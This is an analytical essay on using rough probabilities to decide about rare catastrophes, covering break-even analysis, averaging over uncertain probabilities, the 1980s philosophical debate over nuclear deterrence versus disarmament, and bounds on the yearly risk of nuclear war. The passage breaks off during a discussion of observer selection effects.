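# Rough probabilities of rare catastrophes: when they are accurate enough to guide a choice

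## Precision, accuracy and the break-even probability

Some catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. No two countries have fought a full-scale nuclear war, and no AI system has caused a global disaster. Governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing such events, and any probability they use is rough. A common objection is that the probability "cannot be determined", so nobody can say whether one option is better than another.

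In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debate whether numbers help in judging the risk of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography who turned to nuclear risk in the 1980s, thinks they do. But he concedes that nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, and claims only that one can set an upper and a lower bound. Whether this imprecision matters depends on the decision. A government that would pay for a precaution at either risk doesn't need to know which figure is right, but if it would pay at 2% and not at 1%, the estimate is too imprecise to settle the choice.

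The precision of an estimate is how narrow it is, and its accuracy is how close it comes to the truth, or to what the best available evidence supports. An estimate of 0.0137% for the yearly risk of nuclear war is very precise but may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, while "between 0.1% and 10%" is imprecise and may well be right. For an event that will happen once or not at all, accuracy has to be judged mainly against the evidence. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) treats a probability as a description of somebody's state of information about an event, and on that view an accurate probability is one that fits the information.

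The usual rule for comparing options is that the one with the higher expected value is better. An option's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 0.3% chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected value of minus $30 billion. A probability estimate is accurate enough for a choice when the ranking of the options is the same for every probability consistent with the evidence.

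A rough estimate can be accurate enough to guide a choice. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares two yearly risks of nuclear war. He would accept a risk of one in 100 million, which is about the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike. At a risk of 1%, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, so an estimate that might be off by a factor of a hundred is still good enough to tell them apart.

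### Four complaints in one phrase

People who say that a probability cannot be determined may mean that no exact figure is available. That is true of almost every probability outside games of chance. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of global warming of more than four degrees by 2080, where it is hard to see how anyone could defend a probability of 0.75 over 0.75001. Being unable to tell 1% from 2% is a coarser case of the same problem, and it does harm only if the better choice at 1% differs from the better choice at 2%.

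People who say that a catastrophe's probability cannot be quantified may mean that nobody has observed a frequency, or that experts have no agreed method for producing a figure. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study ordered by the US Congress, reports little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of either event. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, written after he had run the White House office that reviews federal regulation, describes a related case in which individual officials each trust some figure, but the government as a whole can agree only on a range. These problems affect a comparison of options only indirectly. Without an observed frequency, more probabilities remain plausible, and a wider range is more likely to include some that would change the ranking.

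Or they may mean that no figure is good enough for the decision at hand. If they are right, the comparison fails, because some of the probabilities that remain possible favour one option and some favour the other. But the width of a range isn't enough to establish this, since a range spanning a factor of a thousand can be good enough for one purchase while a range spanning a factor of two is useless for another.

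The last possibility is that nobody knows which option is riskier, which makes the options very hard to compare. Learning the current probability of catastrophe will not remove this doubt, because the doubt is about how much each option raises or lowers that probability. Sunstein describes a milder form, in which regulators know that a rule makes a financial crisis less likely but cannot say by how much. Sometimes an option's effect on the probability is easier to judge than the probability itself. The National Academies committee calls the policy relevance of an overall figure for nuclear risk "unclear", but thinks that assessing how the risk varies between options can help people decide.

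### Where the choice flips

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p* of happening this year. A precaution costs *c* a year and removes a fraction *r* of that probability. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the probability falls to (1 − *r*)*p*, and the total expected cost is *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The precaution is the better option when the loss it averts, on average, is larger than its price:

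*rpL* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*rL*).

The quantity *c*/(*rL*) is the break-even probability, at which the two options have equal expected value. Weather forecasters have long used the special case in which the precaution works perfectly (*r* = 1). *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the rule for this case, which is to act whenever the forecast probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss. If evacuating a city costs a tenth of the loss a hurricane would otherwise cause, the governor should order the evacuation once the chance of the hurricane passes 10%. The paper includes human suffering in the loss, so using the rule requires putting a number on that suffering.

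Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Then *rL* is $1 trillion, and the break-even probability is $1 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 0.1%.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Loss averted, on average | Net gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 0.09% | $0.9 billion | −$0.1 billion |
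| 0.1% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 0.3% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 3% | $30 billion | $29 billion |

A range of 0.3% to 3%, which is roughly Hellman's for nuclear war, is enough to settle this choice. The precaution is worth taking at both ends of the range, so research that narrowed it would not change the decision. A range of 0.01% to 1% does not settle the choice, because the break-even probability of 0.1% falls inside it. The position of a range matters as well as its width. A range of 0.2% to 20% also spans a factor of a hundred, but it would settle the choice because all of it lies above 0.1%.

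US regulators call this kind of reasoning break-even or threshold analysis, and they use it when they cannot quantify a benefit. Sunstein gives the example of a property company that needs $800 a month in rent for an investment to be worthwhile. If less desirable apartments in the area rent for $900, the company can treat that as a lower bound on its own rents and invest without a more precise estimate. He thinks the method works best when such a bound is available. Otherwise, it at least identifies the missing information. For the range of 0.01% to 1%, the missing information is only whether *p* is above or below 0.1%, not its exact value.

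In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot produce a reliable best guess will do any better with bounds. He argues that agencies that have approved similar projects for years without an accident come to treat the risk as negligible, and that groups that discourage dissent rule out unlikely disasters too early. His examples include the failure to foresee that a tsunami might lead to a reactor meltdown. This is a good objection, but it is stronger against some ranges than others. Setting the top of the range too low does no harm if the whole range lies above break-even, but it can lead to a mistaken decision to do nothing. In the example, the decision to buy would change only if the bottom of the range were too high by a factor of more than three.

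The other inputs can be wrong too. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion instead of $10 trillion, break-even doubles to 0.2%, which is still below 0.3%. If the precaution also removes only 5% of the risk instead of 10%, break-even doubles again to 0.4%. That falls inside the range of 0.3% to 3%, so the range no longer shows whether the precaution is worthwhile. A rough *p* can therefore be accurate enough only if *r* and *L* are not too rough.

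In his exchange with Hellman, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf rejects the whole calculation, replying that people need no numbers because any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable. In the formula, this means a break-even probability of zero, which requires either a free precaution or an unlimited loss.

A less drastic departure is to care about more than the average result. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and does ten times as much damage as protection costs. The warning policy with the lowest average loss raises a false alarm on 8% of the days when nothing happens, while the policy that best limits extreme losses does so on 23%. Someone who dreads very large losses may therefore reasonably act at a lower probability than the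 one the break-even formula gives for stakes measured in dollars.

### The price of a wrong choice

If *b* is the break-even probability, then *c* equals *rLb*, and the net gain from the precaution, *rpL* − *c*, equals *rL*(*p* − *b*). A wrong choice therefore costs *rL* times the distance between *p* and *b*. In the example, each hundredth of a percentage point costs $100 million. A government that buys the precaution when *p* is really 0.09% wastes $100 million of its $1 billion, and one that declines when *p* is really 0.11% forgoes the same amount.

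Errors close to break-even therefore cost little, so being unable to tell 1% from 2% matters less. The difference affects the choice only if break-even lies between the two figures, which for the precaution in the example means a price between $10 billion and $20 billion a year. At $15 billion, the wrong choice would cost $5 billion whichever figure was true. That is a lot of money, but it is a third of the price and a small part of what is at stake.

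Mistakes can cost more when the range is wide, because it includes values far from break-even. With a range of 0.01% to 1%, a government that wrongly buys wastes at most $0.9 billion, while a government that wrongly declines forgoes up to $9 billion. This difference alone doesn't justify buying, because it doesn't account for how likely *p* is to be near 1%.

### Averaging over an uncertain probability

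Somebody who is willing to say how likely the different values of *p* are needs only the average *p* to make the choice. The net gain *rL*(*p* − *b*) is a straight line in *p*, so its average is *rL* times the difference between the average *p* and *b*. The best action is therefore the same whether the estimate is "somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, averaging 0.2%" or "exactly 0.2%". Howard derives from logical consistency that the right probability to use for a single occurrence, when no further information is expected, is the mean of the distribution and not the median, which some had suggested.

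The restriction to a single occurrence matters. Suppose that two nuclear plants share the same unknown yearly chance of failure, which is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so the mean is 1%. If failures are otherwise independent, the chance that both plants fail is the average of *p*², about 0.018%, nearly twice the 0.01% that a definite 1% would give. A failure at one plant also raises the probability that the other will fail from 1% to about 1.8%, because it is evidence for the higher figure. Howard shows with a numerical example that this increase can be large when the initial probability of failure is low. A second restriction is that the precaution must work equally well whether the risk is high or low. Otherwise the choice depends on the average of the product *rp*, and averaging *p* alone will mislead.

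Beliefs about the probability of a rare catastrophe often span several factors of ten, and the mean then differs greatly from the median. Suppose someone spreads belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 10%, so that each factor of ten gets the same weight. The median is the geometric midpoint, about 0.03%. The mean is the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its ends, or 10% divided by 11.5, which is about 0.87%. With break-even at 0.1%, this person would decline the precaution if they used the median but buy it if they used the mean. Three fifths of the belief lies below break-even, so they think the precaution will probably turn out not to have been worth its price, but they should buy it anyway because the mean is above break-even. Farber warns agencies about this case, saying it is a mistake to ask only whether the harm is more likely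 than not to exceed break-even when there is a small but significant chance that it exceeds it by a large margin.

Given the same spread of belief, further research is worth at most about $0.5 billion to this person. That is how much they would save on average by learning *p* exactly before deciding, because they could skip the precaution when it would be a waste.

The 0.87% mean depends mostly on where the top of the range is set. The stretch between 1% and 10% holds one fifth of the belief but supplies nine tenths of the mean. Lowering the top to 1% reduces the mean to about 0.11%, barely above break-even, and shrinks the net gain from $7.7 billion to less than $0.1 billion. Lowering the bottom a thousandfold, to one in a billion, reduces the mean only to 0.54%. When a catastrophe has never happened, how high its probability could be is usually the least certain thing about it.

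Spreading belief "evenly" also requires judgment, because the result depends on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Chandler's argument for this, using an example from climate science. The time that ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls are inversely related and describe essentially the same thing, but a modeller who is evenly uncertain about one cannot be evenly uncertain about the other. The same problem applies to a yearly probability *p*, which corresponds to an average wait of 1/*p* years if the risk stays constant.

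| How somebody spreads belief | Median | Mean | Buy at a break-even of 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale, one in a million to 10% | 0.03% | 0.87% | Yes |
| The same, with the top at 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | Barely |
| The same as the first row, with the bottom at one in a billion | 0.001% | 0.54% | Yes |
| Evenly over the probability, one in a million to 10% | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| Evenly over the average wait, 10 years to a million years | 0.0002% | 0.001% | No |

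The first, fourth and fifth rows cover the same range of probabilities, but their means differ by a factor of more than four thousand. Someone with evidence for one spread over another can reasonably use its mean, but if they picked the spread for convenience, that choice determines their decision.

### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that people should not average without evidence for the weights. They represent belief by a set of probabilities, also called an imprecise probability. The set contains every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open, with no weights attached. One reason to use a set is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed a hundred times and about half the tosses were heads. Those tosses are evidence for a 50% probability of heads. For a coin of unknown bias that nobody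 has tossed, the only basis for 50% is the lack of a reason to prefer either side. The set for the fair coin contains only 50%, while the set for the other coin contains everything from 0% to 100%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set of probabilities to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and uses it to calculate expected values. If the probabilities range from 0.3% to 3%, every member favours the precaution, so the committee can act without averaging their opinions. If they range from 0.01% to 1%, the members' expected values run from a loss of $0.9 billion to a gain of $9 billion, and they disagree about what to do. Philosophers have proposed several competing rules for such cases. Critics say this kind of disagreement leads to paralysis. Defenders reply that sometimes the evidence doesn't rank the options, and that a model of belief should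 be able to represent that.

A divided committee also differs from a person who finds two options equally good. If the precaution and doing nothing were exactly tied, a $50 million discount would make the precaution the better choice. With a probability range of 0.01% to 1%, the same discount only reduces the largest estimated loss from the precaution from $900 million to $850 million, so the committee remains as divided as before.

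## Nuclear deterrence or disarmament: choosing by ratios and rankings

In the early 1980s, several philosophers argued over whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons, without a reliable figure for the probability of nuclear war. They compared two policies. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States threatens to retaliate so that the Soviet Union will not attack. Under unilateral nuclear disarmament, it gives up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union does, and relies on other defences. Hardin, in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, thinks no issue is harder for moral theory than nuclear weapons policy, because using the weapons could do more harm than any earlier human action. The philosophers debated whether a government may intend to kill millions of civilians in retaliation, even if that intention prevents a war. They also debated which policy would have better consequences,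 and this produced several methods for choosing without exact probabilities.

### Fifteen to one

In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) restates an argument he first published in 1982. He compares the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which the United States and the Soviet Union both fire, with the most likely kind after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union fires. He estimates that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. Judged by average deaths, deterrence is therefore the better policy only if nuclear war would be more than fifteen times as likely after disarmament. Lackey did not believe it would be, so he concluded that deterrence fails by this standard.

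Let *w* be the probability of a two-sided war under deterrence, *a* the probability of a one-sided attack after disarmament, and *N* the number of people a one-sided attack would kill. With a ratio of exactly fifteen, deterrence costs 15*wN* lives on average and disarmament costs *aN*. Deterrence is better when

15*wN* < *aN*, which is the same as *a*/*w* > 15.

The death toll *N* cancels, as does any factor that multiplies both probabilities. The argument therefore depends on the ratio of *a* to *w*, not on either figure separately. The table uses illustrative death tolls of 10 million for a one-sided attack and 150 million for a two-sided war.

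| War under deterrence | Attack after disarmament | Expected deaths under deterrence | Expected deaths after disarmament | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.5 million | 1 million | Disarmament |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 15,000 | 10,000 | Disarmament |
| 1% | 20% | 1.5 million | 2 million | Deterrence |

Both risks are a hundred times smaller in the second row than in the first, but the ranking is the same. Someone who doesn't know whether the chance of nuclear war is 1% or 0.01% can still use the argument if they can tell whether an attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely.

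That ratio is unnecessary if *w* is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. Since no probability exceeds 100%, *a* cannot then be fifteen times *w*, and deterrence would lead to more expected deaths even if disarmament made an attack certain.

### How firm are the two ratios?

The figure of fifteen compares the most likely war under each policy, but expected deaths depend on the average over all possible wars. Suppose the most likely one-sided attack would kill 10 million people, but one attack in five would kill 100 million. The average is then 28 million, and a two-sided war that kills 150 million is only about five times as deadly. Deterrence would lead to fewer expected deaths if it made war six times less likely. The average for two-sided wars could also be higher than their most likely toll, which would raise the ratio again.

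Nuclear winter could move the ratio in either direction. The hypothesis, published in 1983, is that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth. If only a two-sided war would produce enough smoke, the ratio might be far above fifteen. But Goodin (1995), in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, mentions a suggestion that an arsenal as small as the one France was then about to have might be enough. If so, a one-sided Soviet attack could also cause a nuclear winter, and the ratio would fall towards one.

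The ratio of the probabilities is harder to support. Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka both criticized the argument in 1983, and Lackey answered them the same year in *Disarmament Revisited*. McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, credits Hardin with two reasons why American disarmament might lead to a Soviet strike. The Soviet Union might attack the United States to stop it from rearming, or attack China once American weapons no longer deterred such an attack.

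McMahan replies that stopping rearmament would mean destroying every nuclear reactor in the United States, and that the worldwide fallout would deter the Soviet Union from trying. On China, he thinks American retaliation was extremely unlikely anyway, so Soviet leaders would be held back mainly by the damage to their reputation. The first reply is open to doubt, because a few strikes on weapons factories might delay rearmament for years without touching the reactors. Still, both replies give reasons to think *a* would be modest, and Lackey needs it only to be less than fifteen times *w*.

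People can sometimes know a ratio better than either of the numbers in it. If Soviet leaders were more aggressive than Americans believed, both *w* and *a* would be higher than estimated, and some of the error would cancel in the ratio. But a high rate of false alarms mostly raises *w*, since a mistaken launch matters most when two countries have missiles aimed at each other. If the estimates of *w* and *a* could each be wrong by a factor of ten, for unrelated reasons, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The true ratio could then be 300 when the estimate is three, so the estimate couldn't establish whether the true ratio is below fifteen.

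The ratio also depends on the length of the period. Suppose the yearly chance of war under deterrence is 0.1% and the yearly chance of attack after disarmament is 3%. The ratio is thirty, so deterrence is the better choice over one year. Over a century, the chances of at least one failure rise to about 9.5% and 95%, and the ratio falls to ten. Disarmament is then the better choice if each policy can fail only once. Rendall (2022) argues that analysts should pay less attention to the low probability of nuclear war in the short run, because states cannot sustain deterrence indefinitely. On Lackey's count, a longer period does favour disarmament as long as the yearly risks stay constant and the government never changes its policy, but both assumptions become harder to believe as the period lengthens.

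### Adding a second disaster

In his restatement, Lackey counts only lives. He acknowledges that many people also worry about nuclear blackmail after disarmament, and says he dealt with it elsewhere. For most of his opponents, the main drawback of disarmament was that the Soviet Union might use such blackmail to dominate the United States.

Once the risk of domination is included, the choice depends on the overall level of nuclear risk as well as the ratio of *a* to *w*. Suppose that war has a 1% chance under deterrence and an attack has a 2% chance after disarmament. If the loss of life in a one-sided attack counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.15 under deterrence and 0.02 under disarmament, a difference of 0.13. If disarmament also raises the chance of domination by ten percentage points, it is better only if domination is less than 1.3 times as bad as a one-sided attack. If both nuclear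 risks were a tenth as large and the ten-point increase stayed the same, domination would have to be less than 0.13 times as bad for disarmament to be better.

Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, describes the problem as a choice between a policy with a small chance of the worse disaster and a policy with a larger chance of the milder one, when nobody knows how large the risks or harms are. He points out that comparing only the best and worst outcomes of each policy ignores how likely they are. He wants a rule that uses whatever people do know, but he considers every rule philosophers have suggested controversial.

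Kavka proposes such a rule, first published in 1980, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks consequences still matter when nobody can calculate a reliable expected value, since the possible outcomes may still differ enormously. His rule is for choices under what he calls "two-dimensional uncertainty", where the person choosing has no trustworthy numbers for how likely or how bad the outcomes are, but can reliably rank them by likelihood and by badness. They may be sure, for example, that nuclear war is worse than Soviet domination without being able to say how many times worse.

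In these circumstances Kavka recommends the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. War and domination both count as disasters, and he judges war under deterrence to be less likely than domination after disarmament, so he thinks deterrence is the better policy.

The principle has some appeal when only one outcome is acceptable, but it treats the disasters as interchangeable. Choosing the policy with the lower combined probability of war and domination gives the same answer as expected value would if the two were equally bad, but Kavka ranks them differently. A defender could reply that the principle is meant to preserve the best chance of an acceptable future, not to approximate expected value. The reply is coherent, but anyone who accepts it must be willing to give up a small reduction in the chance of nuclear war for a slightly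 larger reduction in the chance of domination, however much worse the war would be.

Other rules for avoiding disasters also have logical problems. Peterson proved that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other criteria for good decisions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these proofs to cases where people lack probabilities or cannot compare the values at stake, which defenders of the principle had hoped would be exempt.

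### McMahan's alternative

In his 1983 essay, McMahan starts from a different rule. One policy is better than another if it lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a significantly less bad one. The rule applies only if the rise in the second probability is not significantly greater than the fall in the first, and the policy has no other bad effects large enough to cancel the gain.

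McMahan argues that disarmament meets these conditions. A disarmed United States could not strike first, so the Soviet Union would have almost no reason to strike pre-emptively. An accidental Soviet launch could not set off an exchange of missiles either. If the Soviet Union tried to dominate the United States through blackmail, it would almost certainly provoke American rearmament and frighten other countries into building weapons, and Soviet leaders would then have to control a large and hostile population. McMahan concedes that disarmament would still raise the risk of domination, by an amount he calls "a matter of speculation". He finds it hard to believe that this risk would rise much more than the risk of war would fall, but his conclusion depends on this judgment.

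The comparison also depends on what counts as a nuclear war. McMahan reserves the term for extensive use of nuclear weapons, and he counts a few Soviet strikes meant to force a surrender among the harms of domination. This makes it easier to show that disarmament reduces the risk of nuclear war, but it also makes domination a worse outcome. Lackey would count the same strikes as a one-sided nuclear attack, so "the risk of nuclear war after disarmament" means different things in the two arguments.

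McMahan's rule follows from expected value if war is bad enough. Disarmament has the higher expected value when the fall in the risk of war, multiplied by the badness of war, exceeds the rise in the risk of domination, multiplied by the badness of domination. In other words,

(badness of war) / (badness of domination) > (rise in risk of domination) / (fall in risk of war).

If the rise is no greater than the fall, the right-hand side is at most one, and war only has to be the worse outcome. If the rise is greater, war has to be worse by a larger factor. McMahan likewise says that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the increase in the risk of domination people should accept.

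### Why a ranking is not enough

Kavka's principle conflicts with this rule if deterrence is more likely to avoid both disasters. McMahan replies that Kavka has not shown that deterrence is more likely to do so. Even if war under deterrence is less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, the Soviet Union might come to dominate the United States despite deterrence, and nuclear war might happen despite disarmament.

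The three sets of numbers below, which are only illustrations, prove the point. Each assumes that at most one of the disasters happens.

| Case | Deterrence: war + domination | Disarmament: war + domination | More likely to avoid disaster | Expected value favours disarmament if war is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% + 4% = 9% | 1% + 6% = 7% | Disarmament | 0.5 |
| B | 5% + 1% = 6% | 2% + 10% = 12% | Deterrence | 3 |
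| C | 5% + 4% = 9% | 1% + 10% = 11% | Deterrence | 1.5 |

In all three cases, war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka supposes. But the Disaster Avoidance Principle favours disarmament in case A and deterrence in cases B and C.

McMahan identifies the missing assumption. If war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence, deterrence must have the lower total, because it is the sum of two smaller numbers. In Case B, for example, 5% is less than 10% and 1% is less than 2%. If war after disarmament is less likely than domination under deterrence, the rankings leave the answer open. Cases A and C show that even a complete ranking would not settle it. Both have the same order, from most to least likely: domination after disarmament, war under deterrence, domination under deterrence, and war after disarmament. Yet the principle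 gives opposite answers in the two cases. The choice depends on whether the gap between the top two probabilities is larger than the gap between the bottom two, which a ranking doesn't show.

McMahan thinks the missing assumption may well be false, because war after disarmament would be very unlikely. He adds that supporters of deterrence could hardly dismiss the risk of domination under deterrence when they had themselves argued that small weaknesses in the American position could allow the Soviet Union to force a surrender. This argument works against anyone who made both claims, but a supporter who thought the American position secure could accept numbers like those in case B.

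Disarmament could still be the better choice in Case B. It lowers the risk of war by three percentage points but raises the risk of domination by nine. McMahan's rule gives no answer here, because the rise is much greater than the fall. If war is *k* times as bad as domination, the expected loss is 5*k* + 1 under deterrence and 2*k* + 10 after disarmament, so disarmament has the smaller expected loss when *k* is greater than 3.

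Someone who accepts these probabilities therefore only needs to know whether war is more than three times as bad as domination. McMahan would say it is, because a nuclear war might kill most people in the countries involved and could prevent future generations from existing. A person can be sure that war is at least ten times as bad without being able to give an exact number. That person knows more than a ranking, but Kavka's principle doesn't use the extra information.

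Both writers admit exceptions. Kavka, as quoted by McMahan, concedes that if nuclear war under deterrence is very likely, avoiding disaster becomes "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting the damage matters more. McMahan concedes that deterrence might be the rational choice if disarmament made domination almost certain. Suppose deterrence carries a 60% risk of war and a 30% risk of domination, while disarmament would remove the risk of war but make domination certain. Disarmament would then raise the risk of domination by 70 points, not much more than the 60 points by which it would lower the risk of war. But it would also eliminate the 10% chance of avoiding both disasters. Kavka's concession supports disarmament in this example and McMahan's supports deterrence, so neither rule is as decisive at high levels of risk as it first appears.

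### Possible, impossible and certain

Goodin rejects even the rankings. He first argued in 1985 that nobody has a sound basis for any probability of nuclear war. A few decades of peace are too short a record, rival theories of how wars begin give different predictions, and people who guess at probabilities tend to be overconfident. He thinks experts cannot even tell whether cruise missiles, space-based defences or the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make all-out war more or less likely. He describes relying on deterrence as "playing the odds without knowing the odds", because the most anyone can say for it is that it will probably work.

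He proposes asking only whether each policy makes an outcome impossible, possible or certain. When probabilities are very unreliable but judgments about possibility are reliable, a government should try to make terrible outcomes impossible. He argues that American nuclear disarmament, combined with purely defensive conventional forces, would make all-out nuclear war impossible. Even a minimally rational superpower would not launch a full-scale nuclear attack on a country that posed no nuclear threat, because conquerors don't want to destroy what they hope to win. He assumes that there are only two nuclear superpowers and that the one that keeps its weapons is neither mad nor genocidal.

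When Goodin presented the argument at a conference, Lackey objected that by the same logic people should remove every potentially lethal object from their homes. Goodin answered that people have long experience with guns, carving knives and legs of lamb, so they can reasonably estimate how often these are used for murder, but experience with nuclear weapons is too short for such estimates. His answer is fair because his rule applies only where probability estimates are unusually poor.

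A more serious difficulty is that disarmament does not make all-out war strictly impossible. Goodin calls an outcome impossible when no credible scenario leads to it, but he acknowledges that credibility comes in degrees, which amount to ordinary probabilities. If there is even a tiny chance of a full-scale attack after disarmament, all-out war is possible under both policies, and his three categories no longer distinguish them. Disarmament may still be much safer, but we have to compare probabilities to say so.

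Goodin assumes that other countries would recognise a mad or genocidal leader in time to rearm, and this assumption brings probabilities back into his argument. Colin Gray, another participant in the conference, objected that people are bad at predicting such leaders and that changing a country's defences can take a decade or more. Goodin replied that no leader can start a nuclear war on the first day in office, and that the quickest useful response might take less than a decade. Kavka raises a similar problem for governments that plan to strengthen a weak deterrent only when a reckless adversary appears, and recalls how long the Western democracies took to recognise the threat from Hitler. If Kavka is right about the delay, Goodin needs to estimate how often such leaders come to power and how often others notice in time. The evidence for that estimate is no better than much of the evidence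 he rejects.

Goodin's treatment of the costs also gives deterrence no credit for the chance that it prevents all-out war. He argues that if preventing such a war matters at least as much as everything else combined, disarmament must be the better choice, because it secures that goal and perhaps some of the others, while deterrence can at best achieve only the others in full. But if deterrence has a 95% chance of preventing all-out war, this argument leaves out most of the case for it.

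A weaker version of his position is still defensible. Experts may be unable to say whether one more missile makes war more likely, but still have good reason to think that removing one of the two large arsenals makes all-out war much less likely. McMahan's argument requires only this claim about the risk of war and a limit on how much the risk of domination would rise.

### A smaller arsenal

The choice between deterrence and disarmament leaves out intermediate policies. Sterba writes in *Ethics and Nuclear Strategy* that Lackey supported disarmament partly by comparing it with strategies he called "victory" and "détente". McMahan suggests considering minimal deterrence, in which a country keeps the smallest arsenal that will reliably deter a nuclear attack and uses it for no other purpose. He thinks this policy might reduce the risk of war without increasing the risk of domination, provided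 the remaining weapons could survive a first strike.

If he is right, a ranking is enough to show that minimal deterrence is better than a large arsenal. A policy that lowers one risk without raising the other has the higher expected value, however likely or bad the disasters are, as long as nothing else offsets the gain. Kavka, who defends deterrence, also considers minimal deterrence far superior to the superpowers' actual policies. The two philosophers disagreed about disarmament, but they could make this comparison without settling how much worse war is than domination.

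Adding this third option also makes disarmament harder to justify. Suppose that in case B a minimal arsenal would reduce the risk of war from 5% to 3% and leave the risk of domination at 1%. Full disarmament would then lower the risk of war by only one more percentage point, to 2%, but would still raise the risk of domination by nine points. It would have the higher expected value only if war were more than nine times as bad as domination, rather than three times. McMahan recommends minimal deterrence at least as a first step, partly because the Soviet reaction would be evidence of how the Soviet Union would respond to full disarmament.

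Ratios and rankings of nuclear risks are not enough when the comparison is with something outside nuclear policy. Lackey compares deterrence with driving, supposing that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. At that rate, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He asks whether anyone can honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe. Answering him requires an absolute probability, but a rough one is enough, because it only has to show whether the risk is above or below one in 10,000 a year. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing accidental launches also needs an absolute probability, because it must weigh the risk against a price in dollars that stays the same however small the risk is.

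## The yearly chance of nuclear war: choosing by bounds

Hellman estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war by ruling out figures that are clearly too high or too low. He wanted to judge between the views of two former US defense secretaries. James Schlesinger said in 2009 that the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", whereas Robert McNamara had said that keeping nuclear weapons in fallible human hands indefinitely "will destroy nations". Hellman thinks it is hard to tell who is right when both sides speak in generalities.

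In his exchange with Cerf, Hellman begins with figures that nobody would defend. At a risk of 1% a day, the world would have less than a 3% chance of getting through the next year without a nuclear war. At one in a million a year, deterrence as currently practised could last about a million years, which he finds far too optimistic given the number of near misses. He also rejects 10% a year, because countries had relied on nuclear deterrence for about sixty years without using a nuclear weapon in war. He rejects 0.1% a year because it implies about a thousand years of present policies before a war, and he expects many dangerous crises in that time. That leaves about 1% a year, which he says covers a range from roughly 0.3% to 3%.

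Hellman adds no evidence when he narrows the range to between 0.3% and 3%. Those are simply the figures that round to 1% when rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. Ruling out 0.1% and 10% does not rule out 0.2% or 5%, so his argument supports a wider range than the one he reports, and both ends are worth checking.

### Sixty years without a war

If the yearly chance of war is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of sixty years without a war is (1 − *p*)^60. The table also gives the chance of at least one war in 85 years, roughly the life expectancy of a child born today.

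| Yearly chance of war | Chance of sixty years without one | Chance of at least one in 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 84% | 23% |
| 1% | 55% | 57% |
| 3% | 16% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

Hellman is right to reject a yearly risk of 10%, which would give sixty years without nuclear war only about a one-in-500 chance. But at 3% a year, the chance is 16%. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5% chance, and by that convention the cut-off is about 4.9% a year. The upper bound from this record is therefore near 5% a year, not 3%.

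This upper bound falls slowly as years pass without nuclear war. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, so by 2026 the record covers 71 years and the upper bound is about 4.1%. The record would have to cover 98 years to exclude a yearly risk of 3%, and almost 300 to exclude 1%. It gives no lower bound, because a risk of zero would fit it best.

The risk has certainly not been constant. In his chapter on risk assessment, Hellman guesses that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. The upper bound still holds if the risk varies. For a given average, uneven risks make a long period without nuclear war slightly less likely than constant ones do, so a constant rate that is too high to fit the record is also too high as an average.

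### If nobody were left to count

The calculation assumes that people would be around to notice if a war had happened. If a full-scale war would leave nobody able to study the question, then everyone who studies it will find that no such war has happened, whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 10%. They therefore can't use the record to estimate the risk of that kind of war.

In a less extreme case, a war would leave some fraction *s* of the people who would otherwise have been able to ask. If *S* is the chance of sixty years without war, the proportion of possible askers who find a clean record is

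*S* / (*S* + *s*(1 − *S*)).

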